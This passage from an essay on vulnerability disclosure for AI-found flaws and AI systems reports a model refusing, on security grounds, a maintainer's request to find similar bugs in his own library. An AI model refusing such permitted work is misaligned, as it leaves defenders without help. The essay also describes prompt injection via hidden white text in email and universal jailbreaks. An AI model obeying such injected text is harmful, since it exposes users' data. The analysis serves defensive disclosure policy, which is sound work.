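The set was small, though, so each vulnerability changed the result by nearly seven percentage points. It also consisted mostly of flaws in websites and open-source tools that the team could reproduce in a laboratory, so it can't represent vulnerabilities in general. The security researcher Chris Rohlf objected that working exploits for many of them were already online and that the agent could search the web. If the agent found some of those exploits, the experiment partly measured its ability to look things up, and the description might have been useful mainly as a search term.

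The 7% figure is now the most dated part of the experiment, because it measured what a 2024 model could do without a hint and models have improved a great deal since. Red Hat notes that Mozilla and Anthropic found 22 security bugs in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine, then 271 more when they searched the whole browser. The model had no published record of those bugs to read. If an attacker's model can do the same, withholding a record hinders the attacker much less than it would have in 2024.

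Vulnerability records still matter, even though cheap AI models can detect some flaws when given the relevant code. After Anthropic announced the findings of its Mythos model in April 2026, the security company Aisle isolated the vulnerable code that Anthropic had pointed to and gave it to small, cheap models that anyone can download. *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead* (jericho.blog, 2026) reports that all eight models detected the most prominent flaw, and that one of them cost 11 cents per million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words. Finding a flaw in millions of lines of code is a different problem, and a typical CVE record narrows that search by identifying the faulty component.

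Attackers can also learn from a published record that a flaw is real. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, Valsorda (2026), who once led the security team for the Go programming language, argues that finding possible flaws has become easy and that the hard part is working out which ones are genuine. Valsorda takes this as a reason to worry less about confidentiality, since attackers can ask their own models and probably face the same bottleneck. But the bottleneck could equally be a reason to worry more, because somebody has already validated the flaw in a published record, and an attacker who reads it can skip the slowest step.

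The way a record helps an attacker has therefore changed more than the amount it helps. In 2024, it supplied an idea that the model could not have generated. In late 2026, it mostly saves the attacker from searching the wrong code and investigating false alarms. This helps little if the attacker has already chosen a product and has the resources to examine it thoroughly, but it helps more if the attacker is looking for a vulnerability in any widely used product.

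### How attackers found their targets in 2026

Google's figures suggest that many attackers still prefer to start from public information. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) examined disclosures and attacks in the first eight months of 2026. Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, according to Greig's *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (2026). Google counted 141 vulnerabilities that were disclosed and exploited in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025. At that pace, the total for 2026 would be about 212, two-thirds more than in 2025.

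Google attributes the rise to attackers quickly building exploits for high-risk vulnerabilities, rather than to a surge in zero-days, which are vulnerabilities that attackers use before the developer knows about them. Its researchers think attackers may find it easier to have AI compare software versions and read patches, advisories and proofs of concept than to look for new vulnerabilities. They can't be sure, because an attack seldom reveals how the attacker prepared it.

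In one of Google's examples, an autonomous agent from Hacktron AI discovered a vulnerability in BeyondTrust's software. The vulnerability was made public in February as CVE-2026-1731, and Google saw one group of attackers exploiting it within four days of disclosure and five more within seven. They stole data, gave themselves greater privileges and installed software that mines cryptocurrency. These attacks began before a user who waits a fortnight to install updates would have installed the fix.

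The BeyondTrust case is also far from typical. Greig cites a CISA count of more than 67,000 new CVE entries by September, so Google's 141 exploited vulnerabilities come to about two in every thousand. The two counts use different methods and nobody sees every attack, but most published records don't lead to known attacks. A database has to decide what to publish before anyone knows which records will lead to attacks. Severity gives some guidance. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google: AI Is Changing the Pace and Profile of Vulnerability Discovery* that Google found vulnerabilities discovered by AI are more likely to let an attacker run commands on somebody else's computer.

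In apparent contrast, Google's *M-Trends 2026* report put the mean time to exploit at minus seven days, meaning that attacks began, on average, a week before the patch. The mean was about 63 days in 2018 and 2019 and fell below zero in 2024. These figures might suggest that attackers no longer need patches or advisories.

This kind of average can mislead because it covers only vulnerabilities that someone exploited, and a few very early attacks can lower it sharply. Suppose attackers exploit nine vulnerabilities three days after the patch and a tenth 100 days before it. The mean is then about minus seven days, even though the patch came first in nine of the ten cases. So the figure is compatible with Google's finding that most of the recent growth comes from known vulnerabilities. It does show that a long embargo protects the attacker for some flaws.

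### Ten minutes

Anil Madhavapeddy helps maintain cohttp, a library for building web servers in the OCaml language. In August 2026 he received a private report of a flaw that the finder had discovered with Anthropic's Claude Fable model. A web server is supposed to serve files from one folder only, but an attacker could request a file elsewhere on the machine from cohttp by encoding its path. vuln.today's *Cohttp* explains that the library checked for forbidden paths before it decoded the request, so the encoded path passed the check.

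In *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, Madhavapeddy (2026) reports that before studying the proposed patch in detail, he asked Fable to look for similar problems in the same code. Fable refused on security grounds, but DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, found several related flaws. His agent then wrote a working exploit in under a minute. After discussing possible repairs with the finder, he publicly posted a fix for other programmers to review, which normally takes a few days. About ten minutes later, his web server was receiving requests that tried exactly this kind of encoded path.

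Madhavapeddy concludes that automated watchers monitor public code and that an embargo no longer provides extra time. The first conclusion is plausible, but his logs are weaker evidence for it than they appear. Scanners try paths like these on web servers all the time, whether or not anyone has just posted a fix, so the timing is strong evidence only if such requests were previously rare on his server. The case also involves a single server, and a probe does not show that anything was stolen.

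His own test is harder to dismiss, because it required only a rough idea of where to look and what kind of mistake to look for. It did not depend on a copy of the patch or on a stranger's intentions. He adds two cases documented by the security company Sysdig, both in software for building AI applications. Attackers first tried to exploit a flaw in marimo, a programming notebook, nine hours after the advisory, although nobody had published a proof of concept. The first attempts against Langflow, a tool for assembling AI systems, came after 20 hours.

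Whoever probed for the cohttp flaw can't have learned of it from the CVE entry, which vuln.today dates to 29 August, a week after the patched version came out. Withholding the record for another month would not have hindered attackers, and users who rely on CVE entries to learn what to update would have waited longer for a warning. Once a fix is public, withholding the record is likely to do more harm than good unless the record contains much more than the fix reveals.

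### Can an embargo still hold?

Embargoes leaked well before AI. In 2023, as jericho.blog recounts, the firmware maker Phoenix Technologies published its advisory on a group of flaws called LogoFAIL eight days early, apparently by mistake. In 2009, at least six separate people or teams reported the same Windows vulnerability. The blog's example from May 2026 is Dirty Frag, a flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Hyunwoo Kim had reported the flaw privately, and developers had fixed it in public code without saying it was a security problem. The researcher Brad Spengler posted a link to the change with no comment. Another researcher saw the link, worked out the vulnerability and published an exploit on 7 May, five days before the embargo was due to end. Kim then released the full details.

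Nobody in that chain needed inside information, and AI makes each step easier. Even so, the Dirty Frag case shows that it is hard to hide a repair that anyone can read. It is weaker evidence about embargoes that keep the repair private too. The PHP embargo held until almost the end, even though two teams had found the same flaw independently.

Maintainers argued over these questions on oss-security, a public mailing list about open-source security, after Jeremy Stanley started a thread there on 28 April 2026. Stanley coordinates vulnerability reports for several large projects. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Stanley, 2026), he described a deluge of reports from researchers using AI. He was tempted to assume that anything one person finds with a language model is easy for others to find, and to stop working on such flaws in secret. Bachmeyer (2026) agreed that people should treat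 these vulnerabilities as already public. Lang (2026), who works on cryptography at Red Hat, added that independent groups using AI were reporting the same flaws to his team during the embargo. He didn't say how often, so his message can't be used to set a value for *r*, but it does show that quick rediscovery was happening.

Willy Tarreau went further and argued that embargoes now work against security, because users stay exposed for as long as developers hold back a fix. He had started merging and releasing fixes quickly, leaving unnecessary details out of the notes for each change. This is close to the silent fixes that CISA advises companies against. In a message that Ruano Rincón (2026) quotes, Yves-Alexis Perez objected that quiet changes also hide security fixes from the people who package the software for others. An attacker can have an AI agent read every change, but packagers don't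 have time to read them all.

Dahlman (2026) gave the best reply to Stanley's suggestion. He asked whether the finder had run a small free model on a home computer or had spent tens of thousands of dollars on computing. Anyone can easily rediscover the first kind of flaw but not the second. Tarreau doubted that this difference would last, since a determined person can run a small model repeatedly until it finds the flaw. The two disagree about whether the rediscovery rate is high for every AI-found flaw or only for shallow ones. The 2017 Android figures support Dahlman's view because they differ between easy and hard flaws. Nobody has yet published equivalent figures for flaws that today's models find.

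Dahlman also pointed out that dropping the embargo does not help get a flaw fixed. AI has made vulnerabilities easier to find without making secure code equally easy to write, so maintainers fall behind under any disclosure rule. Treating every report as an emergency would interrupt them and slow them down further. Another participant in the thread, posting as ROI AI, argued similarly that private reports let volunteers deal with problems more on their own schedule, while public ones "add timeline pressure and enable attackers".

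But private handling takes work too. Stanley said that his projects already had a 90-day limit and that their processes were "bursting at the seams". Each secret report needs a restricted discussion and a private patch, and only a few trusted people can help with it. In October 2026, the project behind curl, which a huge number of programs use to transfer data, stopped asking for privacy in most cases. It now asks people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in its public tracker, alongside ordinary bugs. In *Dear Open Source Developers*, Bressers (2026) urges other open-source projects to do something similar. This reserves the effort of secrecy for flaws where an attack would do the most damage. Maintainers also avoid a decision about each minor report, but somebody still has to judge the severity before choosing where to send it, and a finder can get that wrong.

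Coopersmith (2026) listed the Linux kernel and three widely used internet address servers among the projects moving in the same direction.

Red Hat, which distributes Linux to businesses, has given the fullest defence of coordination. Fox makes the company's general case for a process built on human trust. A Spanish version, MuyLinux's *La comunicación responsable en la era del “Vulnpocalypse”* (2026), adds that every step from confirming a finding to advising operators still needs experts. Trust matters because these experts work for different organisations, some of them competitors, and each has to believe that the others will keep the finding secret.

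Even a very short embargo can give defenders useful time to prepare. *Your Embargo-Breaking Blog Post Isn't Security Research. It's Marketing Bullshit* (Space Rogue, 2026) describes a dispute in November 2026 over the early disclosure of a serious vulnerability. The security company Semgrep, Space Rogue's employer, had less than a day's notice, which its staff used to add detection to their product and write warnings to customers. Another company then published about six hours early, before the patch was out. Semgrep sells protection and benefits from early access, so it had a commercial interest in objecting. Still, defenders were making good use of the embargo, and customers would have had a patch to install when it ended.

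Much of this dispute concerns two separate issues, because Fox is defending coordination while Tarreau and Madhavapeddy are attacking long periods of secrecy. If a trusted group has enough staff, ten days serves as well as ninety for preparing a patch, testing it and warning the operators who need a head start. Red Hat itself treats an embargo as broken if details leak before the agreed date, and moves to immediate public disclosure. The evidence from 2026 supports short embargoes for severe flaws that are being repaired much more than it supports long waits while nobody is working on a repair.

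When a flaw is published, some readers will have no patch to install, or will learn that attackers have already exploited it. In CX Today's *Anthropic Exposes the Enterprise Patch Gap as Exploitation Hits "Minus Seven Days"*, Red Hat's Vincent Danen says that in such cases the patch hardly matters and "it's everything else" that slows an attacker down. For instance, a company that limits what its email assistant may send has some protection against flaws it doesn't know about. Large firms can often afford several such protections, but the bookkeeper's firm probably can't, so it depends much more on a patch or a plain warning.

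### When embargoed details pass through AI services

Stanley's original message raised the newer danger that an AI model could learn about an embargoed flaw from one user and reveal it to another. Maintainers now use AI services to write patches and advisories, including for flaws that are still secret, and some of these services train later models on customers' text.

Dahlman thought this unlikely during an embargo. The list's rules allow at most 14 days of secrecy for flaws reported through it, and training a large model takes far longer. He thought even 90 days was probably too short for training to be the main concern, and he doubted that services share stored text between customers. His reasoning covers only one route, and it gets weaker as new models come out more often or an embargo lasts longer.

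Dahlman was more worried about ordinary leaks. Anyone who receives a secret may pass it on, and an AI service is one more recipient, with its own staff, storage and security problems. He also quoted a statement from Cursor, an AI programming tool, that its agent could by design read files without asking for confirmation, except those the user had listed as off limits. A maintainer who uses such an agent and keeps a confidential report in the same folder as the code could therefore accidentally send the report to an outside company.

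Maintainers who avoid AI altogether for embargoed work may take longer to produce a patch, which gives others more time to find the flaw. Running a model on their own computer avoids most of the risk of using a shared AI service, although that model may be less capable than the attacker's. Stanley ended the discussion without banning anything, but said he would keep reminding colleagues to avoid unnecessary embargoes and to be careful with shared AI services during an embargo.

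## Which AI flaws fit the software model, and which do not?

The dispute over embargoes is mostly about how long a developer needs to write a patch, but for some AI flaws nobody knows how to write one.

Coordinated disclosure grew up around a particular kind of mistake. A programmer gets a few lines of code wrong, somebody notices, and the programmer corrects those lines. The process works well when five things are true:

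- **The bug is bounded.** It sits in an identifiable part of a product, so a record can list the affected versions.
- **Somebody owns it.** The finder knows whom to tell.
- **A test is repeatable.** The developer can reproduce the problem, then run the same test again to check the repair.
- **A patch is possible.** The embargo has a natural end.
- **Users can install the patch.** Publication leaves them safer than before.

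Conventional computer flaws can break these assumptions too. Spectre and Meltdown were hardware flaws. Their fixes came slowly and slowed computers down, according to *Securing AI* (Lohn and Hoffman, 2022), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). AI flaws break the assumptions more often, but not all of them do.

### Four flaws against five assumptions

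Code bugs in AI products fit the software model best. For example, a memory error in TensorFlow, a popular library for building machine-learning systems, was recorded as CVE-2018-10055. In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) see no difficulty in handling such bugs in the usual way. Many AI products, however, run on the developer's own computers. Cattell and colleagues point out that outsiders can't see which version of such a product they are using, and can't reproduce a flaw after the developer has changed the product. But the developer can fix the flaw for every customer at once.

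The email assistant's flaw is a prompt injection, meaning that the model treats an outsider's text as an instruction. Part of the flaw is in the product, which lets incoming text trigger an outgoing message. This is a bounded mistake that the company is responsible for and can correct. The other part is in the underlying model, which can't reliably tell the customer's requests from other text. That problem may be a different company's responsibility and may affect every product built on the model. Cattell and colleagues add that the danger depends on the setting. A model that is vulnerable when connected to a mailbox may have no vulnerability as a simple chatbot without access to anything.

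Testing is harder as well, because a model may respond differently to the same input. Suppose the white-text email works on 3% of attempts. A developer who tries it 20 times has a 54% chance (0.97²⁰) of never seeing it work, and might reasonably close the report. The developer would need 99 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. A fix is hard to verify for the same reason. If a new version cuts the success rate to 0.3%, most short tests will find nothing, but an attacker who sends a thousand emails can still expect about three successes.

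A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse, and a universal jailbreak does this across many kinds of request. No particular line of code is at fault. The developer can train the model further or add filters that screen inputs and outputs, but these usually lower the success rate without bringing it to zero. If the same method works on several companies' models, each company is responsible only for its own model, and no one is responsible for addressing the method across all of them. Fixes to a hosted model are easy to install, though, because the developer controls the only copy.

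That advantage disappears once a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, because anyone who has them can run the model. People copy the file, retrain the model for other purposes and pass it on. Spring and colleagues give the example of Faster R-CNN, an image-recognition system from 2015. Its creators released it for one programming language and later for another, and other people rebuilt it for several more frameworks. Finding every version derived from a model like this would take a lot of work.

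After a model's weights are released, a corrected version still helps if the weakness endangers the people who run the model, because they have a reason to switch. If the weakness lets them remove the model's safeguards, anyone who wants to misuse the model will keep the old copy. Delaying publication can give other people time to prepare, but it can't get every copy fixed. Released weights still do best on repeatability, because the file never changes and another researcher can test exactly the same model years later.

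| Assumption | Code bug in an AI product | Prompt injection | Universal jailbreak | Weakness in released weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded bug | Yes | Partly: the product's permissions are bounded, the model's confusion is not | No | Rarely |
| Owner | Yes | Often split between the product's developer and the model's | One for each model, none for the method | The original developer, but not for every copy |
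| Repeatable test | Yes, though a hosted product may change | Only as a success rate | Only as a success rate, and somebody must judge the answers | Yes, on an unchanged file |
| Patch | Yes | For what the product may do, not for the model's confusion | Usually only a mitigation | A new version, which leaves old copies as they were |
| Users can install it | Yes, or the developer does it for them | Usually | The developer does it for a hosted model | Willing users can, and attackers won't |

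### Could a model have a CVE identifier?

In 2020, Spring and colleagues used a thought experiment to examine which AI flaws fit the software model. They started with a real CERT/CC notice about gradient descent, the standard procedure for training neural networks. An attacker can craft inputs that make a classifier trained this way give a wrong answer the attacker has chosen.

The notice seemed to qualify for a CVE identifier under the rules of the time. If there was no secure way to use an algorithm, one identifier covered every product that relied on it. MD5, an algorithm that computes digital fingerprints of files, has a CVE entry and served as a precedent. But unlike MD5, which has a standards body responsible for it, gradient descent has no responsible party.

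The severity score caused more trouble. The usual scoring system is based on the reasonable worst case, and a classifier might be steering a car, so Spring and colleagues gave the flaw the maximum score of 10. A classifier that sorts apples at a supermarket checkout would get the same score. Several analysts at CERT/CC preferred to list the problem as a general category of weakness instead. Many organisations require their staff to fix anything with a CVE identifier promptly, and here the staff would have had no patch to install.

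The second candidate was narrower. Other researchers had designed a T-shirt pattern that hid its wearer from two systems for detecting people in images. An identifier for those two trained models could come with practical advice, such as making staff wear a uniform or switching to infrared cameras, because a heat pattern is much harder to print on a shirt. The drawback is the number of entries, since every trained model known at the time was vulnerable to an attacker who knew its defenses, and every released model would therefore have had an open entry.

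The CVE list may already include a flaw in a machine-learning model. It has an entry for a flaw in Face ID, Apple's face-recognition lock, which Apple fixed by improving the machine-learning models. Spring and colleagues make no recommendation for or against identifiers, but their two cases suggest that a record is more useful when it names something specific that somebody can change.

They also foresaw conflict over disclosure, because machine-learning researchers typically published attacks without warning anyone, while security researchers expected to wait for the developer to fix the flaw. An academic who needs to publish quickly has little reason to accept an embargo if no fix is coming.

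### The argument that existing processes will fail

Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2025) are much more pessimistic, arguing in *Mind the Gap* that adapting existing processes to AI security reporting is "doomed to fail". This criticism comes partly from inside the database community, since Sean McGregor wrote the founding paper of the AI Incident Database.

They note that attacks on AI tend to work against whole families of models. If virtually every model has the same known weaknesses, listing them again for each product teaches people little. They would rather collect evidence of which weaknesses attackers actually exploit, and in what kinds of systems.

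This argument is more persuasive about general techniques than about particular products. Programmers have known for decades that careless memory handling causes vulnerabilities, but Spring and colleagues observe that two browsers with the same kind of mistake get separate CVE identifiers. A customer who knows that language models can mistake text for instructions still doesn't know that a particular assistant will forward password-reset messages.

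A stronger point is that defences are immature. Lohn and Hoffman describe a competition to protect image classifiers against small, deliberate alterations to pictures. The winning entry trained on more than a billion images. Its accuracy fell from 79% to 62%, and the alterations still fooled it more than half the time. In another example, OpenAI noticed a bug affecting GPT-3 but decided that it did not justify retraining the model, at an estimated cost of $4.6 million. Models and budgets have changed a great deal since then, but developers still have to weigh a partial defence against its effects on the rest of the product.

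Causes are also hard to trace. A model may misbehave because of polluted training data, weights its developer took from someone else, or code that tampered with the model. Bieringer and colleagues think it may sometimes be impossible to prove which of these is responsible. The security team and the AI team, or two companies, can then pass a report back and forth, each believing the problem belongs to the other.

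Finally, companies keep their models and data confidential, so an outsider often can't verify a report. Bieringer and colleagues suggest demonstrating the same weakness on a public model. For example, if a certain string makes a private model repeat sensitive training data, a researcher could show the effect on a public one, and a trusted independent body could confirm that the two cases match without naming the original. Other developers could then check their own models. But if the researcher has misunderstood the cause, the public model may show a different weakness.

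The number of possible reports makes these problems worse. In conventional security, a serious case may involve engineers, lawyers and a communications team. But an attack on a model can happen with any query, so Bieringer and colleagues want simple reports that computers can process. They expect AI agents to add to the work, because an agent's behaviour depends on its tools, its surroundings and its previous actions. A useful report on the email assistant would have to record all three.

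"Doomed" still goes too far, because *Mind the Gap* is a position paper that reasons from the technical literature and doesn't track real reports to see where they failed. Its remedies also keep much of the software disclosure process, including private reporting, a trusted third party and a delay before publication, with harmful inputs released in batches as "disclosure datasets".

In lessons published in 2024 from its handling of AI cases, CERT/CC treated AI systems as software and held that its existing practice should extend to them. *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems*, a Stanford working paper, also favours applying established cybersecurity policy. It argues that many organisations adopting AI don't realise that it has vulnerabilities, and that a familiar process would make them take notice.

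At least one flaw in an AI model's behaviour fits the software model well. Cattell and colleagues recount that researchers who found a way to make ChatGPT reproduce parts of its training data told OpenAI privately, waited the standard 90 days and then published. This ordinary procedure gave OpenAI time to respond. It helped that OpenAI hosted the model and controlled every copy, because a developer that has released a model's weights no longer has that control.

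### Who decides what counts as a flaw?

A spam filter makes mistakes every day, and a user who reports one missed message hasn't found a flaw. Cattell and colleagues think that even thousands of missed messages might call only for an update to the training data. A simple method for getting any message past the filter would count as a flaw. The developer has an interest in where the line between a mistake and a flaw is drawn, and may be the only party with the data to settle a dispute about it.

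Their proposal, Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, uses a model card, a document in which the developer describes what a model is for and what its limits are. They count unexpected behaviour as a flaw if it falls outside that stated intent and scope, which makes the test depend on the developer's promises to users. The process runs as follows:

1. The finder submits sample inputs, the outputs the model should not have produced, and an explanation of how they contradict the card.
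2. The developer checks whether the samples support the claim, and then whether the behaviour is within the card's scope and violates its intent.
3. The developer accepts the report, asks for more data or rejects it.
4. If the developer rejects it, the finder can appeal to an independent panel of adjudicators.

One of their sample model cards is for a malware detector with a stated limit of missing 10% of malicious files. If a finder submits 50 missed files, they prove very little unless the panel knows how many files the finder tried. Fifty misses out of 500 is exactly at the limit, while 50 out of 100 is a serious failure. The finder might have kept only the failures, perhaps without meaning to mislead anyone. The developer might also dismiss a sound report by citing private figures. The panel can examine those figures confidentially, so the finder doesn't have to take the developer's word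 for them.

Accepted samples would go into a permanent test that runs on later versions. Retesting matters more for models than for most software, because retraining can bring back a problem fixed in an earlier version.

The weak point is that developers write their own cards, so a company could exclude the email assistant's flaw by declaring prompt injection out of scope. Cattell and colleagues partly address this with a "common use" clause, which brings a use into scope once it becomes widespread, even if the developer never planned for it. Their panel could also recommend publishing a harmful flaw that remains out of scope. But they don't specify how common a use must be, and a panel has little power over a company that never agreed to take part. They planned a trial at the DEF CON 32 hacker conference in 2024, with detailed model cards, statistical flaw reports and independent adjudicators.

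The panel decides whether a flaw exists, not when to publish it. If the embargo lasted until the appeal ended, a developer could delay publication by rejecting reports. A fixed disclosure date that an appeal does not postpone would avoid that problem.

### Flaws that several developers share

A universal jailbreak may work on five companies' models, and the finder may not know that all five are affected. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard report form, broad disclosure programmes that protect good-faith researchers from legal action, and shared infrastructure for passing a report to everyone it affects. A single submission could then start the disclosure period for all five developers. But unlike companies that use the same faulty library, these developers have no common maintainer whose fix they can copy. They may need five different mitigations,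 and attackers could learn the method from what the first repaired model begins to refuse.

The email assistant raises a more ordinary version of the problem, because its company may rent the model from another developer without telling customers which one. A researcher who reports the flaw to the company reaches somebody who can restrict outgoing mail but can't retrain the model, and the model's developer may never hear of it. Passing reports on to the developer would also help the next product built on the same model.

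### Should the record include a working exploit?

Lohn and Hoffman recommend that disclosures of machine-learning vulnerabilities include working exploits more often, which goes against most of the caution in software security.

One of their reasons is that customers may have to try an attack themselves to find out whether they are at risk. Checking a version number against a CVE record is not enough, because many AI systems adapt to their users, and two customers who started with the same model may end up with different weaknesses. For example, a phone that has learned its owner's face might accept a deceptive image that another phone would reject.

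Lohn and Hoffman also think that users need more information because developers can do less for them. Some official policies instead limit disclosure. The British government does not disclose vulnerabilities in software that is unsupported or insecure by design, reasoning that fixing one flaw would not improve security. Lohn and Hoffman warn that the same reasoning could leave users unaware of the risks in many AI systems, even though users could respond by adding a second sensor, limiting what the system controls or no longer using it.

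Their remaining reason is that exploits for machine learning often fail outside the laboratory. A pattern painted on a missile launcher might hide it from an image-recognition system, but one video frame from the wrong angle could reveal the launcher. An attacker would therefore find such a pattern hard to use even after it was published.

This last reason is weaker now. It fits painted patterns and altered photographs, which were the usual examples when Lohn and Hoffman wrote in March 2022, before ChatGPT. The white-text email doesn't depend on angle or lighting, and anyone can copy it, send it to thousands of people and profit if it works a few times. The case for letting customers test their own systems is still strong, but they can be given a test without it being made public. CSET's advice is therefore a poor reason to publish the exact words of a text-based attack that still works.

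### What AI companies accept

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined how companies handle these questions. They took 264 companies from lists of AI products kept by the market-research firm Gartner. They then looked for disclosure policies on company websites, on bug bounty platforms (which pay researchers for reports) and through web searches, and found 168 policy documents. For the 48 companies that mentioned AI vulnerabilities, they coded the relevant passages by topic and traced earlier versions back to 2018.

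They sorted the companies into three groups:

| Approach | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Explain how to report AI flaws | 46 | 17% |
| Have a reporting channel but don't address AI flaws | 115 | 44% |
| Exclude AI flaws or have no reporting channel | 103 | 39% |

The last group makes companies look more hostile than they are. Only seven of its 103 companies explicitly refuse reports of AI flaws, and Piao and colleagues found no channel for reporting any kind of vulnerability at the other 96. The first group looks slightly more welcoming than it is, because eight of its 46 companies send AI reports to a separate address outside the main programme and pay nothing for them. A policy that doesn't mention AI vulnerabilities is hard to interpret. Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, had such a policy, but it had patched a prompt injection that let an attacker run code.

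Companies that develop models did better than the rest. About half addressed AI vulnerabilities, and only 8% had no disclosure channel. Companies that sell data science and machine learning platforms were the most likely to have no channel, at 68%.

Piao and colleagues also counted how often policies put specific flaws in or out of scope. The counts are small but fit the five assumptions closely.

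| Kind of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data the user should not see | 9 | 0 |
| Actions the user has no permission to take | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by questioning it) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements by a model) | 1 | 6 |

Companies readily accept an AI flaw when it breaks a familiar security rule, whatever technique the attacker used. They are more reluctant when the complaint is about what the model says, and their reasons closely resemble the list of assumptions. Meta excluded problems that nobody can consistently reproduce, and OpenAI excluded some that it could not fix directly. Google rejected jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session and because preventing them completely may be infeasible. The first reason is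 weak for a universal jailbreak, because a person who gets dangerous instructions in a private session can use them to harm somebody else.

A flaw that a bounty programme excludes can still cause harm, but its finder may have nobody to coordinate with, and so less reason to keep it secret.

The policies also match recorded incidents poorly. Piao and colleagues linked 320 entries in the AI Incident Database, from 2011 to 2024, to companies in their sample. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of these incidents, but only 5% of the companies accepted such problems as vulnerabilities. Research papers from four major security conferences matched the policies more closely and focused mostly on technical attacks. Companies still lagged behind the research. Academics published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but no company stated that it would accept reports of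 one until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. Companies responded faster to prompt injection, and the software company Asana was already inviting reports of it in 2020.

Some of the mismatch comes from the database's reliance on the press, since journalists are more likely to hear about an offensive chatbot than about a vulnerability that a company quietly fixed. The mismatch also matters less for secrecy than it appears to, because an attacker usually gains nothing from reading a complaint about discrimination, so the complaint rarely needs an embargo. A company should still have somewhere to receive such complaints.

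The study's data end in August 2025, and at least one prominent entry is out of date. In March 2026, OpenAI opened a public bounty programme for abuse and safety risks that don't qualify as security vulnerabilities. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* reports that the programme covers third-party prompt injection, which was the email assistant's problem, and that OpenAI's safety and security teams can transfer reports to each other. A finder who isn't sure how to classify a flaw can therefore report it to either team.

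## What do existing AI databases publish, restrict or leave out?

A finder who can't reach the right developer may instead send a report to one of several databases, including the AI Incident Database (AIID). The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) is a non-profit catalogue of AI failures. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Independent researchers run AIAAIC, a repository of "AI, algorithmic and automation incidents and controversies". Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, runs 0DIN, which pays people for discovering flaws in generative AI. MITRE, which maintains the CVE list, also runs AI Incident Sharing.

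| Database | Source of records | Private submissions | Who sees what | Written rule on delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Public documents, which editors check and summarise | The submitter can stay anonymous, but the source must be public | Everyone sees the records and the source text | None in the editors' guide |
| AVID | Published CVE records, automated tests, reports from companies and individuals | Yes, but not anonymously | Everyone sees the published records | None found |
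| OECD monitor | News articles | Not yet | Everyone sees the records | None, only a processing lag of one to four days |
| AIAAIC | Submissions, which its staff review | Yes, with a real name and email address | Everyone sees the repository | None found |
| 0DIN | Finders, whom it pays | Yes | Everyone sees disclosed flaws; customers see more; the affected developer can ask for the full report | Model flaws: until 0DIN judges them mitigated. Application flaws: up to 120 days |
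| MITRE AI Incident Sharing | Anyone who submits an incident | Yes | Trusted contributors see anonymised data | None found |

### Records made from public documents

Anyone can submit a public document to the AI Incident Database, along with its web address, author, dates and complete text. An editor then attaches it to an existing incident or writes a new one, with a description of about 500 characters. Atherton and McGregor, in the second version of their guide, dated 1 October 2026, rank regulators' notices, court filings and companies' own disclosures as the best sources for an editor to start from, followed by independent reporting. Editors can start from a social media post if it is the only direct evidence and they can preserve or corroborate it.

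In March, the email assistant's flaw would have counted as an issue rather than an incident, because the guide excludes most proofs of concept from incidents. An editor can make an exception if the source documents a concrete event. If the researcher had described the flaw in a blog post, an editor could have filed the post as an issue, and the archive would then have held its full text. Classifying something as an issue therefore does not keep the details secret.

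The June theft would qualify as an incident. The guide's template for descriptions includes the mechanism, so a good description would reveal most of the attack.

Atherton and McGregor's guide gives editors no rule for withholding details that would help an attacker. Its list of situations in which an editor should stop and consult the detailed guidance includes a disputed date and the possible naming of a child, but not an unpatched flaw. Editors may pause work on a record when later reporting undermines its central claim, and they may depart from the rules to make a record more accurate, more legible or fairer to the evidence. An editor who left out the white text to protect other customers would be doing so for a reason the guide does not mention.

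This omission is partly reasonable, because an attack is usually no longer secret once a public document describes it, and an editor who refuses to record it mostly inconveniences people who want to learn from it. But the guide doesn't cover whether the document's author knew about an embargo. The bookkeeper, for example, might describe the theft on social media without knowing that a patch was two weeks away.

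The OECD also relies on news coverage, but it has automated most of the work. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) and unrelated news. Another model writes the summary from three leading articles. The monitor keeps only a few of the roughly 1,000 AI events it processes each day, though the methodology gives the number as 10 in one place and 30 in another.

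The OECD's system runs daily on events that are one to four days old. This delay gives the press time to cover them and is unrelated to patching. The published steps do not include a check for security-sensitive detail, and the OECD does not independently verify the articles. The OECD is developing a form for direct submissions. If these included information the press had not reported, it would need a policy on what to keep private.

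In its form *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, AIAAIC promises to handle all reports "in strict confidence", but it also invites reports for addition to a public repository. The promise presumably protects the person who submits a report, but it gives little indication of whether AIAAIC would wait for a patch before publishing the details of a vulnerability.

AVID publishes both old and new information. Majumdar's *What's New in AVID* describes a rebuilt database with 277 new reports. Some come from published CVE records, so those weaknesses were already public. Others come from automated tools that try attacks on language models, or from companies such as the security firm Wiz. A test result can be new even when the attack is old, because it shows that the attack still works on a particular model.

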